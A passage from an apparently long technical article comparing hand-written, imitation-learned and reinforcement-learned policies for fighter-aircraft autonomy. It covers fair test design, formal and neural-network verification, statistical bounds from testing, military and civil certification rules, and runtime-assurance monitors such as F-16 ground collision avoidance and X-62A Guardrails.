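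The learning side was also handicapped because Toubman couldn't get a better reward to work in the simulator used for this trial. In earlier experiments, that reward had improved performance by 12.6 per cent over the simple win-or-nothing version. Toubman concluded that the generated models were "valid to a moderate extent" for training, but left open how much trainees learn from them. The trial is decent evidence that a machine can vary professionals' logic without instructors noticing much loss of quality.

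### Three kinds of policy in a narrow corridor

Search's Tunnel study is the only one of these tests that includes written, cloned and trial-and-error policies. The simulated F-16 had to fly down the corridor without touching the walls. One of the two written policies was a general-purpose autopilot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which steered towards a point at the far end. The other was a controller that Search built from two equations. If y is the aircraft's vertical distance from the centre, x its sideways distance, and Δ the change over one time step, the controller commanded a pull N and a roll rate P of

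N = −0.002y − 0.2Δy

P = −0.001x − 0.1Δx.

Both equations respond mostly to movement. An aircraft holding steady 50 feet off-centre gets the same correction as one on the centreline that is drifting away at half a foot per step.

| Policy | Reached the end? |
|---|---|
| Autopilot | Reliably |
| Two-equation controller | Reliably, but with more wandering |
| Clone of the autopilot | Reliably |
| Clone of the two-equation controller | No |
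| Reinforcement learning, few distance readings | Sometimes |
| Reinforcement learning, many distance readings | No |

The failed clone is the most informative result, because the controller it copied could do the task. Search reports that the controller and its clone both managed pitch much better than roll, and suggests that the F-16's lower stability in roll was the reason. A less stable aircraft needs earlier corrections, and a smaller range of settings will keep it under control. The two-equation controller's roll settings were within that range, but a clone with slightly wrong settings could fall outside it, and its errors would then accumulate.

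The clone of the autopilot succeeded even though the autopilot stayed closer to the centreline and so probably demonstrated fewer recoveries from large errors. This suggests that engineers should choose a teacher whose flying still works when copied imperfectly. The result doesn't refute the theory of compounding error, in which the growth of errors also depends on how strongly the teacher's behaviour steadies the aircraft.

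Search concludes that engineers should use the simplest reliable method that can do the job. That is sensible advice for flying down the middle of a corridor, but the comparison with reinforcement learning was uneven. The two equations received the aircraft's distance from the centre directly, while the reinforcement learner had to work out its position from distances to the walls. The clones learned to move only the stick. Search also describes their inputs inconsistently, saying in one place that the cloned networks received an array of zeros instead of distance readings and in another that they received the same readings as the reinforcement learner.

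On a larger map with enemy missile sites, the autopilot completed only some of the runs that required rapid changes of height and heading. The study supports using written logic to keep to a path, but it provides almost no evidence about tactics because it had no human demonstrator and no opponent in the corridor.

### Seven agents and no overall winner

The US Air Force's research laboratory paid eight firms, led by the training company Aptima, to develop artificial opponents for pilots. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training* reports that seven agents fought in more than 70 scenarios with different starting positions, weapons and fuel. The researchers scored them on 11 measures, including kills, time spent within range of enemy weapons, and hits on their own side.

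After two years, Aptima called the results "spotty". Every agent did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and an agent could be good at one tactic and poor at another within the same fight. Aptima's summary doesn't link the scores to the methods, so the results don't show whether learned or written behaviour did better. When results are this uneven, a test with few scenarios can mislead. If one agent is better in 40 scenarios and another in 30, a test of five could favour either, depending on which five the researcher picks.

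Aptima proposed using this unevenness by having software choose the agent that best suits each trainee and scenario. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* reports a four-year contract worth more than $5.2 million to build that software. The company therefore has a commercial interest in agents with different strengths, but the uneven results are believable because the project had not set out to find them.

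Pilots also want more from an agent than the ability to win. Källström and two co-authors surveyed 25 pilots, who thought it very important in every phase of training that someone could explain an agent's behaviour afterwards, such as why it had fired a missile. This favours state machines and behaviour trees, which an instructor can inspect. But for advanced training, pilots also wanted opponents that could find and exploit flaws in their tactics, and the researchers reported that hand-written behaviour often seems static and predictable. Pilots also wanted opponents to make realistic mistakes, so the policy with the highest score may not be the best for training.

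The same researchers also tested learned agents alongside people. Three aircraft had to intercept three intruders controlled by behaviour trees. Teams of three agents succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, as did teams of two agents and one human. When two aircraft chased the same intruder, the humans were quicker than the agents to notice and switch targets. The agents also turned almost constantly, since their reward depended only on distance.

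The human participants were simulator engineers, not fighter pilots. The experiment also didn't include the obvious hand-written alternative, a rule that sends the nearest free aircraft to each intruder. Including it would have allowed a direct comparison of written and learned teammates.

### Why beating a script proves little

Most new simulators do include written opponents. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, present an open simulator for fights beyond visual range, with scripted opponents that range from one flying straight ahead to an "aggressive" and a "tactical" one. Policies choose changes in heading, height and speed and decide when to fire, while conventional controllers do the flying. In one experiment, each policy flew five types of fighter against a fixed rule-based opponent, with 960 fights per type:

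| Policy | Average wins | Wins in the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on five aircraft types | 55% | 66% |
| Learned, trained on the F-16 only | 47% | 53% |
| Written ("Rule A") | 20% | 32% |

Sun and Tan say that their results don't support any ranking of algorithms, even though learning seems to have clearly won. They designed the experiment to test whether a policy would work on different aircraft. When they gave every aircraft the F-16's flight controller, the average for the policy trained only on the F-16 fell from 47 to 21 per cent, about the same as Rule A's. The learned policies had also trained on this kind of duel. Rule A is a single script, and the experiment doesn't show how much work went into it or how well a better one would have done.

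A scripted opponent can be much weaker than its label suggests. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular test in which learned policies command units in a computer-game battle, was supposed to pit them against the game's built-in player at its "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that a team acting at random earned the same rewards at every difficulty level, to at least the tenth decimal place. After removing the built-in player, the researchers concluded that it had never issued any orders and that the enemy units were following one fixed command to advance and attack.

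A learner that trains against only one opponent may do poorly against others, even if that opponent is strong. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) trained defenders in a mathematical game against an attacker that played perfectly. They did well against that attacker but much worse against a different one that should have been easier to beat, because they had learned to answer the first attacker's habits. Designers have since tried to make it harder for learners to rely on one opponent's habits. *MARPO* (2025) describes a version of the StarCraft test that switches at random between several scripts.

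The amount of training can also reverse the result. In the team battles of *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), all six learning methods still lost to the scripted opponents after 40 million steps of play. They needed between 51 and 166 million steps to start winning half their games. After up to 250 million, the best of them won 579 of 600 games against the same scripts. Neither the early result nor the late one would mean much unless the comparison also counted the work of writing the scripts.

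Replacing the script with learned opponents doesn't make a test fairer if the same team trains them. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) reports that its agents won 80 per cent of ten-against-ten battles. Their opponents used attacking, positioning and defending policies that the same researchers had trained, but picked among them at random because they had no commander to choose. Supporters of written logic have also built their own opponents. Burgin and Sidor tested their rules against their own team's older program.

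### The missing experiment

A fair test would give hand-written, cloned and trial-and-error policies the same simulated aircraft and low-level flight controllers. Each policy would receive the same imperfect sensor data, including false warnings and lost tracks, and would choose from the same actions. That would remove the differences in information that spoiled the comparison in Tunnel.

The budget has to cover people as well as computing. The organisers could give every team the same sum of money and the same number of hours with the same group of pilots. The team writing rules would use those hours for interviews, the cloning team for recorded flights, and the reinforcement learning team for advice on rewards. The organisers should test the policies at several points during development, because the best method for a small budget may not be the best for a large one. Each method also needs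 at least three independent teams, because with only one, nobody could separate the quality of the method from the skill of the engineers.

Someone with no stake in the result should write the test scenarios and keep them secret until every team has frozen its policy. *SLICR* (2026) offers a small-scale model in the StarCraft test, where policies train against one set of opponents and then face both that set and another containing a harder built-in player and teams trained by a different method. For fighters, the hidden set should include unfamiliar tactics, a longer-range missile, a failed sensor and a damaged control surface. The organisers should publish the results for each scenario, since an average would hide the kind of unevenness that Aptima found.

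Organisers can simulate enough fights to detect small differences between policies. They would need about 1,600 fights per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between winning 50 and 55 per cent of fights, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Sun and Tan's simulator runs duels at about 104 times real speed on a desktop computer, so 1,600 ten-minute fights would take under three hours.

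The organisers should then attack each frozen policy, written or learned, by training a new opponent solely to beat it, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the same attacking algorithm and settings against every policy, so that differences between attackers don't distort the comparison. As *VGC-Bench* (2025) points out in its work on Pokémon battles, the attacker's win rate is only a minimum for how beatable a policy is, because a better attacker might win more often.

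After that, the organisers would reveal one of the hidden changes, such as the new missile, and give each team a week to respond. The test would measure how much effort each repair takes and whether it breaks something that used to work.

Tests with pilots would come last. As in Toubman's trial, pilots would fly against the policies without knowing how each was made, but they would also fly with the policies as their wingmen. The simulator would pause at random moments and the pilot would predict the wingman's next move, to test the claim that cloned wingmen are easier to anticipate. A few flights on the X-62A, which has already carried several of Lockheed's agents in one project, could show whether performance drops more for one kind of policy than for the others outside the simulator, though they couldn't measure win rates.

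## What can be verified in written code and in learned policies

A contest between policies shows which one wins more often. An air force that wants to fly an armed jet beside crewed ones also has to know what the jet will never do, such as dive into the ground or fire without permission. That involves three separate questions:

- Does the software meet its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do?
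- Is the specification right?
- Will the aircraft do well in combat?

For the missile-evasion tree, the specification might require the jet to stop guiding its own missile once an incoming one is 15 seconds away. An engineer can check that the code does this. The check doesn't show that 15 seconds is the right threshold, and no threshold works if the jet can't detect the missile.

| | Hand-written logic | Clone of recorded pilots | Policy trained by trial and error |
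|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the specification | Fairly easy for one rule, hard for a whole flight | Hard, because no part of the network corresponds to a rule | Hard, because no part of the network corresponds to a rule |
| Having the right specification | Hard, because each threshold is somebody's judgement | Hard, because recordings show what pilots did, not what they must never do | Hard, because a reward lets gains outweigh dangers |
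| Doing well in combat | Hard to show without realistic opponents | Hard to show, because resembling pilots is not the same as winning | Easy to measure in the training simulator, hard to show outside it |

### Tracing requirements and covering code

Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. For example, it would link "The aircraft shall not fire unless the pilot has authorised a shot" to the third branch of the example tree, and that branch back to the requirement. Engineers can then find requirements that have not been implemented and code that serves no requirement.

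Test coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. The simplest measure counts lines. DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, sets a stricter one for the most critical software, in which tests must show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Branch 2b of the tree has two conditions, so three tests are enough:

| Own missile needs guidance | Incoming missile more than 15 s away | Keep guiding? |
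|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

With n conditions joined by "and", engineers need n + 1 tests instead of all 2ⁿ combinations.

Code coverage shows which parts of a program run during testing, so it would have exposed the rule in Burgin's dogfighting program that could never run. It would not have exposed the missing term that made the aircraft pull up too gently, because coverage only measures code that has been written.

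Engineers can learn little about a neural network from these methods. The network's program is a short loop that multiplies inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results, so every line can run within a fraction of a second of flight. The behaviour depends on the stored numbers, and nobody can trace a rule about firing to a particular few among a million. Engineers can still trace how they made the network, for example by recording which requirement each batch of training data or each term in the reward was meant to serve. This helps them find the source of a fault, but it doesn't establish what the network will do.

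### Proving that an F-16 will pull out of a dive

A formal proof covers every case at once, and some proofs about written logic are very short. The example tree is a fallback, which stops at the first item that doesn't fail, and the ground check is at the top. So no missile branch can run while the ground branch applies, whatever the inputs.

Proving that the aircraft never hits the ground is much harder, because the proof needs a mathematical model of the aircraft. A crude model treats the jet as a point moving at constant speed V in a dive of angle γ. If it pulls up with a net acceleration a across its path, it flies an arc and loses a height of

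H = (V²/a)(1 − cos γ).

If a jet in a 72-degree dive at 540 feet a second pulls 5 g, at least 4 g remains to bend its path after allowing for gravity, so it loses at most about 1,560 feet in the pull. If it starts at 3,600 feet, it has roughly 2,040 feet to spare. At its descent rate of 513 feet a second, that gives it about four seconds to roll upright and begin the pull.

Those starting conditions come from Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, who point out that proofs about aircraft have often relied on point models like this one. They offered other researchers a more realistic F-16 and three problems of increasing difficulty:

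| Problem | Variables | What to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control | 2 | The speed gets within 5% of its target in 60 seconds |
| Height control | 7 | The load on the pilot stays between −2 and 9 g |
| Ground collision avoidance | 16 | The aircraft stays above the ground |

The study sets these problems and supplies code to simulate them, but doesn't prove any results. A proof is difficult partly because the equations change form. The aerodynamic forces come from tables of wind-tunnel measurements, for example, and the engine behaves differently once the throttle passes 70 per cent and the afterburner lights. Simulation can't replace a proof because it can't cover every case. Testing ten values for each of 16 variables would require 10¹⁶ simulations, which would take more than 300 years at a million per second and still leave gaps between the values.

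Readable code can still produce a bad result. Heidlauf and colleagues' height controller is simple, but in one simulated flight it exceeded the g limit after half a second. They explain that this can happen when the aircraft starts too far from its target height.

A proof for the 16-variable problem would also apply only to its specification and model. The specification requires a height of at least zero above flat ground, and the model leaves out sensor errors and lag in the control surfaces. Some of the test cases change the aerodynamic figures by 40 per cent or more, partly because the real values depend on what the aircraft is carrying. The recovery logic is a simplified version with no connection to the code in the real F-16 system, which had saved seven lives by the start of 2018. That record is better evidence for the real system than a proof about the simplified one would be, although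 it doesn't show that the real system works in every dive.

Formal proof has been useful on a more limited problem, the advice that the collision avoidance system ACAS X gives to pilots. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) comes from a group that has been independently checking the system since 2013, with support from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Another project, which *Case Study* summarises, proved a theorem about which advice is safe and compared it with the advice from a version of ACAS X. The two conflicted in some cases, so the developers had specific pieces of advice to examine.

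### What a network verifier proves

A neural network verifier takes a region of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and tries to prove that

for every x in X, π(x) is in Y.

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a toy network with the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose that x lies between −1 and 1 and that y must never exceed 1.5. Each unit produces at most 1, so y is at most 2. That is true but too loose to prove the requirement. The verifier therefore splits the problem. If x is positive, the second unit produces zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit produces zero and y is again at most 1. The requirement holds in both halves, so it always holds.

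Verifying a network with 300 such units could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the problem manageable by splitting a unit into cases only when necessary. Often, settling about a tenth of the units was enough to determine the rest.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests the solver on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu took its advice from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, and engineers had tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and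 weak and strong turns to the left and right.

Reluplex proved that none of the 42 relevant networks would advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to correct this disagreement by retraining the network.

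One apparent failure was a fault in the specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when an intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations of this rule in 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, and the developers decided that this was acceptable.

Katz and colleagues proved properties of individual pieces of advice, but not that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. They suggested combining their method with others to prove that. Their program also used rounded arithmetic, so they couldn't fully guarantee its answers.

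### Larger networks, narrow questions

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. By the next round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ACAS Xu had become easy for the best tools:

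| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Problems | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186, by three tools |
| A well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36, all by finding a violation |

A network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The problems for the largest network concern small changes to one image at a time, sometimes to a single pixel. The best tool solved only 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems about other image classifiers.

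Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may reduce its performance. One of the classifiers in the competition was trained to resist small changes to its images and labelled 84 per cent of ordinary images correctly. A classifier of the same design, trained to resist changes four times as large, labelled 57 per cent correctly. A fighter policy trained for wide guarantees might likewise lose some agility, but engineers cannot estimate how much from an image classifier.

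Verifiers also make mistakes. The winning tool gave one wrong answer, on a set of problems designed to catch errors, and the fourth-place tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check. Until verifiers can do this, an air force would be wise to require agreement between independently written ones.

A harder obstacle for fighters is writing the requirement as mathematics. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), one current weakness of network verification is that people can express only a limited range of properties. It is easy to specify that an image's label must stay the same if each pixel changes by at most 1 per cent, but hard to specify that a wingman must not abandon its leader without a good reason.

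### Verifying a whole flight

A fighter's policy acts many times a second, and each action changes its next input. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, name the cumulative effect of many decisions as one of the main challenges in verifying collision avoidance. In the notation of Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, slightly simplified, each step of the flight is

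xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + δ(F(xₜ) + Bπ(xₜ) + e),

where F describes how the aircraft moves without control, B is the effect of the controls, e is a disturbance such as a gust, and δ is the length of the step.

A verifier starts with a range of states and calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach one step later. It then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets includes a dangerous state, the aircraft is safe. But each set is usually a little too large, and the excess can grow with every step, so when a set does include a dangerous state, the aircraft may be unsafe or the set may just be too large.

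This limits verifiers to small networks and short flights. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 problems. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, and the flights and other motions lasted between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The tools solved nearly the same set of problems as in 2025. The 40-second problem, a spacecraft docking, remained unsolved. One tool verified five seconds of a quadrotor's flight in 33 seconds, while another took nearly an hour. A third succeeded only after its developers narrowed the range of starting positions and speeds a hundredfold.

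By comparison, Sever and colleagues' clone for the F-16 had 1.08 million parameters and a memory of earlier states. Akinwande and colleagues say that the best verification tools can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of autonomous vehicles. Their method, which analyses the network and the vehicle together, improves on earlier tools but doesn't make it practical to verify a whole dogfight.

In one of Sasaki and colleagues' problems, a collision avoidance system advises a pilot once a second when to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending from about 130 feet above another one, and the specification requires them to stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. If the pilot responds with a moderate acceleration, the system meets this requirement at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet a second but not at 25.5 and 28.5.

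That looks like a defect in the networks, but no network could have passed at 25.5. The strongest climb the rules of the problem allow is a third of a g, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the other aircraft, the separation would be

- after one second, 129 − 25.5 + 5.4 = 108.9 feet
- after two seconds, 108.9 − 14.8 + 5.4 = 99.5 feet.

The aircraft breaks the requirement even with perfect advice, but it isn't about to collide, because the two aircraft will not meet horizontally for another 23 seconds. The specification checks only their heights, and only during the first ten of the 25 seconds. Someone who saw only "falsified" might have retrained the network even though it had made no error.

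An opponent makes the calculation much harder. A verifier can treat the opponent's moves as part of the disturbance, but it must then allow for every possible move. A fighter flying at 250 metres a second and pulling 9 g can be about 360 metres to either side of its original path after three seconds. Engineers therefore have a better chance of proving that a jet stays above 1,000 feet, which depends mostly on the jet itself, than that it never enters an opponent's line of fire.

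### How much clean tests establish

Where proof is out of reach, engineers rely on tests. Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Lockheed reported 27 successful intercepts in HAVE HEAT. If none had failed and all had been independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 10 per cent. But they took place in only eight flights, and intercepts on the same flight share weather, crew and equipment. If each flight's intercepts all succeeded or failed together, there were effectively eight trials, and the bound is 31 per cent.

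Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number to about 47,000. No air force will fly that many test fights. Sun and Tan's simulator could run 30,000 ten-minute duels in two days, but the bound would apply only to duels in that simulator.

When engineers change one branch of a behaviour tree, they can show that the other branches are unchanged and reuse much of the earlier evidence. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the fault. Lockheed's ability to correct an agent within hours is valuable, but a strict tester would restart the test count from zero after each correction.

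The formula also assumes that combat will resemble the tests. Testers choose which situations to try and how often, but in combat the enemy partly determines this. Suppose a policy always fails in a situation that occurs by chance once in 100,000 fights. It has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. An enemy who finds that situation can create it deliberately, as the attackers did with the weakness they found in the Go program KataGo. The fights are then no longer independent, because an enemy who wins with a trick will use it again.

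This applies to written logic as much as to learned policies. It is also the best argument for formal proof, despite the limits of that method, because a proof that the jet never fires without authorisation for any input in a stated range holds no matter which of those inputs the enemy chooses.

### Whether copying pilots makes verification easier

Testers can evaluate a policy trained to imitate pilots by counting how often it chooses the same action as the pilot in recordings held back from training. An instructor can then review each disagreement. For tactics that nobody knows how to specify, "do what a good wingman would do" may be the most useful standard available.

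However, agreement is not a safety property, which is a requirement that something never happen. A score of 99 per cent doesn't show what happens in the other 1 per cent, which amounts to six disagreements a minute at ten decisions a second. Those might all be trivial differences in when to begin a turn, or one might be a missile launch. The *Aero-VPA* clones matched their recordings closely and still failed every mission. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because the clone would copy any mistakes the pilots made. If they underestimated the PL-15's range, for example, the clone would fly into it.

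ACAS Xu's neural networks approximated a table that gave an answer for every situation it covered, so developers could check a network's advice against the table. A fighter policy cloned from recorded pilots cannot be checked this way in situations the pilots never met, because the recordings contain no answers for them.

A cloned policy is no easier to verify than one trained by trial and error, since both are networks. Sasaki and colleagues' problems include a simplified airplane whose controller came from behaviour cloning. All three tools applied to it found a violation, in which the airplane drifted more than one unit sideways. This is weak evidence against cloning, because in the case that one tool used, the airplane starts out moving sideways at about 1.27 units a second, fast enough to reach the limit in 0.8 seconds. A cloned controller for a pendulum met its specification when it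 acted at fixed intervals, but one tool modelled it as acting continuously and found a violation.

Learning by trial and error may even have an advantage, because engineers can build the requirement into the training. For a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, researchers trained one controller by ordinary reinforcement learning and another on whole ranges of states instead of single points. One verification tool took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and about 2 seconds for the second. A similar change might also help with cloning, since the technique was first developed for supervised learning.

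### Rules for weapons and rules for aircraft

In the United States, separate rules cover the use of force and the safety of the aircraft. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, deals with autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or prescribe how engineers should make a control policy. Weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. A jet that attacks only targets a pilot has selected would count as semi-autonomous and generally not need that approval.

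The directive also calls for rigorous verification, realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. These demands are sensible given the arithmetic above, but the directive does not specify a failure rate or a number of trials.

Military authorities decide whether their own aircraft are airworthy, meaning safe to fly. In the US, the handbook MIL-HDBK-516 lists criteria, including some for software. Engineers and the airworthiness authority agree on which criteria apply and how to show that the aircraft meets them, and officials can formally accept a remaining risk. An air force could therefore fly a learned policy that nobody can fully verify.

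Before flight-testing their agents on the X-62A, for example, teams in the Air Combat Evolution programme tested them in simulation and then on the flight hardware connected to a simulation, according to Search. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven" but that every flight test had been low risk. The risk was low because runtime assurance could take control away from an agent, not because anything had been proved about the agents themselves.

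Civil regulators are developing more specific rules for machine learning. These rules don't bind air forces, but military programmes often borrow civil standards. In March 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been preparing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing and certifying aviation systems that use AI. Their work has concentrated on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service.

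Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so a cloned policy would fit these processes more easily than one trained by trial and error. Developers could document where the recordings came from, which situations they cover and how the clone performs on flights held back from training. They would still have to show that the clone is safe in situations caused by its own mistakes.

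## Combining hand-written limits with learned behaviour

Nobody can yet prove that a large learned policy will keep a jet above a given height, but engineers can write a short program that takes over when the policy flies too low. They don't have to choose one method for the whole aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, see this sort of takeover as a near-term route to certifying controllers that are too complex to verify. Hobbs works at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Other combinations divide the work differently:

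| Combination | What engineers write | What the software learns |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Limits, a backup manoeuvre and a switching rule | Everything inside the limits |
| Written tactics | When to use each manoeuvre | How to fly it |
| Learned selector | The manoeuvres | When to use each one |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | The reward | The whole policy, from an expert and from practice |

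### A monitor, a backup and a switching rule

In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the policy's next command. A backup controller can fly one simple manoeuvre that returns the aircraft to safety. A switching rule determines whether the policy or the backup controller flies the jet.

Suppose an uncrewed jet has to stay above 5,000 feet. Its backup manoeuvre is to roll upright and pull up, which takes 2,000 feet. The jet is descending at 500 feet a second, and 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of the recovery. The monitor has to switch at

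5,000 + 2,000 + (500 × 0.2) = 7,100 feet.

At 6,000 feet the jet would still be above the floor but could no longer avoid dropping below it. The monitor therefore has to keep the jet in states from which the backup manoeuvre still works, a smaller set than the limit allows.

The switching height also depends on speed. The height lost in a pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so a jet diving 40 per cent faster at the same angle would need about 3,920 feet to recover. It would be descending at 700 feet a second, and the switching height would rise to 9,060 feet.

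Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second during the flight. For the second method, let h be the height above the floor and φ(t, x) the state that the jet would reach after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre, starting from its present state x. The learned policy keeps control as long as

h(φ(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T,

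and the manoeuvre ends in a state that the jet can safely maintain, such as a level holding circle. Simulation copes better with a complicated aircraft, but its predictions get less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

The engineers also need a rule for handing control back to the policy. If the policy regains control the moment the jet is safe, it may dive again at once, and the two controllers can alternate rapidly. The missile-evasion tree avoided this by continuing its pull-up until the nose reached the horizon. In the traditional version of this design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup keeps control permanently, so a fighter that followed that rule would leave the battle after its first low pull-up.

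The monitor works the same way whatever produces the commands, so engineers don't have to verify it again after retraining a network. Their evidence about the floor remains valid even if they have to repeat all their other tests. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the policy itself, and they advise against using a monitor where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### Ground collision avoidance as a monitor

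The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works as a monitor, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

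Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when a recovery stops being a nuisance. The designers decided that a recovery was a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would just scrape the ground. In the example above, the aircraft descends 750 feet in 1.5 seconds, so a switch above 7,850 feet would count as a nuisance.

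An uncrewed jet has no pilot on board to be annoyed by early recoveries, so its designers could give collision avoidance a higher priority. But recovering early still keeps the jet from using height it may need in a fight.

### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A has a safety system that monitors more than 200 limits and was first proved in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told The Air Current that things still seem to be going wrong just after a trip, then slowly improve. The Test Pilot School left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to carry AI agents.

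The official accounts don't give the number of times a trip handed the aircraft to the safety pilot during AI flights. Kohler counts 21 test flights in the Air Combat Evolution programme. The safety pilots never had to disengage an agent in the dogfights, but that doesn't rule out an automatic trip. According to a DARPA video reported by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Better evidence comes from one flight with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, in the front seat. According to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, so there was presumably no trip on that flight.

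Few trips would be reassuring about the agents, but would also mean that the flights had rarely tested the system with an AI agent at its limits. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilot for the last step of a trip, so its backup has to keep flying until the policy can resume or an operator takes over. In April 2026 the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, but Kohler gives no results.

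### Blending two commands

A sudden switch isn't the only option. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that mixes the pilot's command p with the backup's command b:

command = (1 − λ)p + λb, where λ = e^(−βm).

Here m is the smallest margin the jet would have if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how quickly the backup gains influence. In a made-up example, β is 0.002 per foot, the pilot pushes for 0 g and the backup calls for 2 g. With 1,000 feet of margin, λ is 0.14 and the jet gets 0.27 g. At 200 feet it gets 1.34 g, and at zero the full 2 g.

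The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot flew towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet crossed neither. In others, Guardrails turned the jet away from a boundary on the map while the pilot tried to roll towards it. These are good results because they come from a real fighter with a pilot working against the system. They should largely carry over to an AI agent, since Guardrails handles commands from a human and an AI in the same way.

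In the flights, the measured load also exceeded a 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the floor, and Guardrails began to act relatively far from the floor. A stronger blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot less control. The "formal guarantees" that Singletary and colleagues describe apply to a model that treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. Singletary also runs a company that develops such software.

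### Dividing tactics from manoeuvres

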